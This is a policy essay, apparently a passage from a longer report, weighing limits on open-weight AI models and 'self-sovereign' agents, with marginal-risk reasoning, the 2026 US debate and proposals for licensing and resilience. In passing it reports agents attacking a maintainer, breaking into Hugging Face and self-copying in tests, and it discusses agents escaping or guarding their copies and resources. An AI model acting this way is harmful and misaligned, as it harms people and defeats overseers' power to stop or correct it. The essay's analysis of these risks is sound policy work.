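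Opponents of limits worry about concentrated power, because if only a few companies have capable models, they decide who may use them and at what price. Nvidia's letter adds that closed models can also be stolen, or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports this, since closed models carried it out and Hugging Face used an open-weight one to analyse it. But OpenAI could lock away the attacking model's weights once it noticed the attack, which would have been impossible if they were public. Nvidia also has an interest in open models, because it sells the processors that people use to run them.

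The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* cites research as finding no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. This is hard to accept as a claim about safeguards, since tampering made every model in TamperBench much more harmful. It is more defensible as a claim about the harm people have done so far.

Restricting open models in one country also leaves models from other countries available. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese labs the global default for open weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) accepts that open-weight models pose special risks but argues that the United States should develop safer ones rather than leave the field to China.

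Enforcing a limit could require a lot of government control. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation would take licences for new models and restrictions on closed ones too. They compare this to American restrictions on encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. The courts and the executive branch eventually undid these restrictions, and online commerce now depends on encryption. The comparison shows how hard software is to contain, but encryption mainly protects its users, whereas a capable model can also help them attack others.

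In the United States, licensing might also conflict with the right to free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing scheme.

### How much harm does release add?

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers proposed in 2024 that policymakers judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open-weight models and ordinary tools.

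Whether to restrict an open-weight model depends heavily on what other developers do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals would carry out 100 successful break-ins a month with a new model and 60 without it. Releasing the model would add 40 break-ins a month, or 30 if defenders used it to prevent ten that would otherwise have succeeded. Withholding it for four months, until a foreign company published an equally good one, would then prevent 120 break-ins. If nobody else published one for two years, withholding it for that long would prevent 720.

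By this test, blocking Amazon's Ergo in December 2026 would probably have achieved little, because the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been public for about four weeks. Ergo could still have added risk if it was better at some dangerous task or much cheaper to run. A release that overtakes every other open-weight model adds more risk. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by two to seven months, which gives a rough idea of how long such a release could remain the only open-weight model that capable.

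The calculation is much less certain for rare disasters. If a release adds a one in 10,000 chance each month of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a month, and even a four-month delay is valuable. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is ten deaths a month. Nobody can currently measure this probability well enough to choose between the two figures, so people who agree on the method can still reach opposite conclusions.

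None of the known harm from agents clearly depended on open weights. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer, switched between several companies' models, and OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face. For self-sovereign agents, open weights matter mainly because no company can cut off access to them. Limits on future releases could only keep agents from upgrading to more capable open-weight models, because models that are already public, such as the Qwen model that copied itself in tests, would remain available.

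### The American debate of summer 2026

In 2024 the US Commerce Department saw no immediate need to restrict open models, as Fortune (2024) reported. Two years later, American officials considered measures against Chinese open-weight models, which would be narrower than a general limit on release.

The dispute began when the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of distilling Anthropic's model Fable by training Kimi on its outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions the same day. Other options included a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to a New York Times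 report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The report relied on current and former officials in government and industry, and none of these options seems to have been published in draft.

Nvidia's letter appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing. They also defended distillation as a common technique and said targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading AI lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports 77 signatories.

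Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't affect criminals. He proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This is compatible with Amodei's denial, since his first two proposals would hold back Chinese developers without banning open-weight models.

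Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails a safety test. If the developer could publish it anyway, the test would only warn people. If the developer couldn't, mandatory testing would amount to a licensing requirement for the most capable models. Amodei also says the tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part. He thinks it might, because it too would suffer from a biological attack.

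The Decoder reports that the administration backed away from sanctions and bans "for now" and turned to making American models more competitive. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Mozilla, which signed the letter, says that Washington "debated a ban and declined it", but the administration can still revive the proposals.

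### Which rules reach open-model developers?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, commits six companies to safety controls on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

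1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though President Trump called it morally binding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

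Most of the six have published open-weight models, so an auditor could examine their tests before a release. But monitoring of models in use covers only the copies a company runs itself. The accord also leaves out Amazon, which developed Ergo, and every Chinese developer.

A separate federal scheme, also voluntary, lets developers give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the scheme appeared to leave out open-weight models. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials might add them later.

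Laws that bind open-model developers include the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a safety framework, whether or not they release the weights. However, AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would stop states for three years from enforcing laws specifically on model development.

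None of these measures bans publishing weights merely because other people could modify them. They also do little to constrain someone who downloads a model and builds an agent from it, because they apply mainly to the model's developer.

### Are self-sovereign agents inevitable?

In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues against a complete ban on self-sovereign agents. He argues that such agents will come whatever governments do, and that a ban would push them towards crime. He concludes that the law should allow agents that obey it, under a system of identification.

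Ball expects these agents to appear because the abilities they need, such as planning far ahead and adapting to setbacks, also make ordinary agents useful. An agent with a long-term goal may also protect its money, computers and copies of itself simply because losing them would hinder that goal. One company might prevent this with better training, but nobody can impose that training on every developer in the world. Some agents might escape during tests, and people might release others deliberately.

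This makes it plausible that somebody will eventually launch such an agent successfully, even though no agent has yet become fully self-sovereign. Ball himself is unsure whether there will be many. Agents have to pay for computing, which he considers the only built-in limit on their spread, and they may not earn much. A ban that cannot stop all such agents could still greatly reduce their number. If agents don't copy themselves, the average number running is

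launches per year × average lifetime in years

With 100 launches a year and an average lifetime of one year, about 100 agents run at any time. If a ban deters half the launches and suppliers' refusals cut the average lifetime to three months, the number falls to 50 × 0.25, or about 12. This would be a large benefit if the agents mostly commit small frauds, but much less reassuring if one agent could cause a disaster or if the survivors could copy themselves faster than they were removed.

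Ball compares the arrival of these agents to a new species entering an ecosystem. The comparison also supports a ban on releasing them. British law makes it a crime to release many non-native animals into the wild, even though some arrive anyway. In a comment on Ball's essay, one reader objected that the people building these systems keep describing the result as inevitable. The objection is fair to the extent that a law could change decisions to launch these agents.

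### Would a ban push agents into crime?

Ball supports his second step by arguing that if lawful businesses refused to deal with agents, those that kept running would have to earn money in other ways. He expects fraud and hacking to pay well. He compares a complete ban to the war on drugs, which in his view worsened many of the problems it was meant to solve.

However, an agent shut out of lawful business might run out of money. To keep running, it would need to earn criminal income quickly, keep the proceeds where they couldn't be frozen, and find someone still willing to rent it a computer. The comparison with drugs is also weak because drug users have no lawful source of the banned product, while people who want an agent to write code or book travel can hire one that has an owner.

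Ball also predicts that competition will push pay for agents' lawful online work down to subsistence level. If he is right, letting agents work lawfully won't remove the temptation to commit fraud. An agent that costs $168 a week to run and earns $170 lawfully would give up only $2 a week in profit by turning to fraud, so the threat of losing lawful customers would be a weak deterrent. The threat of losing its computer or savings would be stronger, but authorities could also seize those under a ban.

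Whether an agent responds to these incentives depends on its model and instructions. One agent might shut down rather than break the law, while another, built on a model without safeguards, might steal even when honest work pays well. Nobody has shown that excluded agents turn to crime more often than admitted ones.

### Admitting lawful agents

Ball's third step is to admit lawful agents under his proposed ID scheme, which nobody has built. He expects people to benefit from cheap services, much as they benefit from the oxygen trees produce for free.

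Agents with owners could provide most of the services that ownerless agents would, and a customer who lost money would have somebody to sue. A licence for ownerless agents would therefore need to require a substitute for a liable owner, such as a deposit large enough to cover likely losses. It could also require that a court-appointed trustee be able to stop the program without having access to its money, although the agent would then no longer be completely self-sovereign.

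Ball is less opposed to prohibition than his conclusion suggests, since he thinks deliberate releases of self-sovereign agents may one day be "considered crimes, or at least grave sins". A legislature could punish people who launch agents while still allowing trade with agents that already exist. These two policies would partly conflict, because people have more reason to launch an agent if it can trade lawfully. A law could reduce this problem by requiring approval before launch and refusing IDs to agents whose makers never applied.

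A ban on deliberately releasing self-sovereign agents would work best against known teams with money and reputations to lose, such as the makers of Spore.fun. It would be less effective against an anonymous person who wants to make a political point. It is still easier to justify than a ban on publishing weights, because it would punish only people who have chosen to give up the power to correct their agent, not builders who keep a working off switch.

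### Freedom from corporate control

Many builders of decentralised agents distrust companies that can change a service unilaterally, and Nvidia makes a similar case on behalf of businesses in its letter. An operator can already become mostly independent of such companies by running an open-weight model on their own computer, and can still turn the agent off.

Self-sovereignty reassures investors who fear theft, and it also protects the agent from anyone who might force its operator to act against it. Builders can cite Circle's freeze of 16 business wallets to show that a power to stop payments can harm innocent people. This is a good argument for a quick appeal against any use of an off switch, but a weaker one for having no switch, because the people an agent defrauds also need protection.

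### Preparing for attacks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capable models to stay widely available whatever governments do. They argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover, should become central to managing AI risks, and they call it the most neglected defence. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) already argued for adapting society as well as controlling how developers build and release AI.

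In an essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that governments could pay experts to look for weaknesses in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and reward people who report them. Governments could also screen orders for synthetic DNA, because a person with instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. These measures work whether the attacker is a person, a closed model or a self-sovereign agent.

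Amodei would reply that some defences take too long. A four-month delay in releasing a model gives software companies time to fix many faults, but a vaccine programme might need years. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that DNA screening doesn't have to wait for a vaccine. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI leaves the physical steps difficult enough for screening to catch an attacker.

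The two acknowledge that resilience has a political weakness. It requires many agencies to spend money and work together, which the American government has a poor record of doing. They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run. The value of such a delay would therefore depend almost entirely on whether defenders used the time to make repairs.

### Evidence that could change minds

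Each of these positions depends on predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

| Position | Evidence that should count against it |
|---|---|
| Limit the release of capable weights | Controlled tests in which attackers with an unrestricted open model do little better than attackers with existing tools |
| Keep release open | A serious attack traced to an open-weight model whose abilities were not available elsewhere |
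| Punish people who launch unstoppable agents | Launches that continue at the same rate after successful prosecutions |
| Admit lawful agents under identification | Admitted agents that commit as much crime as excluded ones, or excluded agents that mostly run out of money |
| Put resilience first | Hospitals and other weak targets that stay exposed long after governments fund repairs |

Government testing centres such as AISI and CAISI could collect the first kind of evidence now, since both already test open-weight models. They would need to compare people using the new model with people using older models and ordinary tools, because a high score alone doesn't measure how much the model adds. Evidence about self-sovereign agents is harder to get while there are none to observe. Researchers could start with simulated economies in which only some agents can get lawful work, and count how many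 in each group commit fraud.
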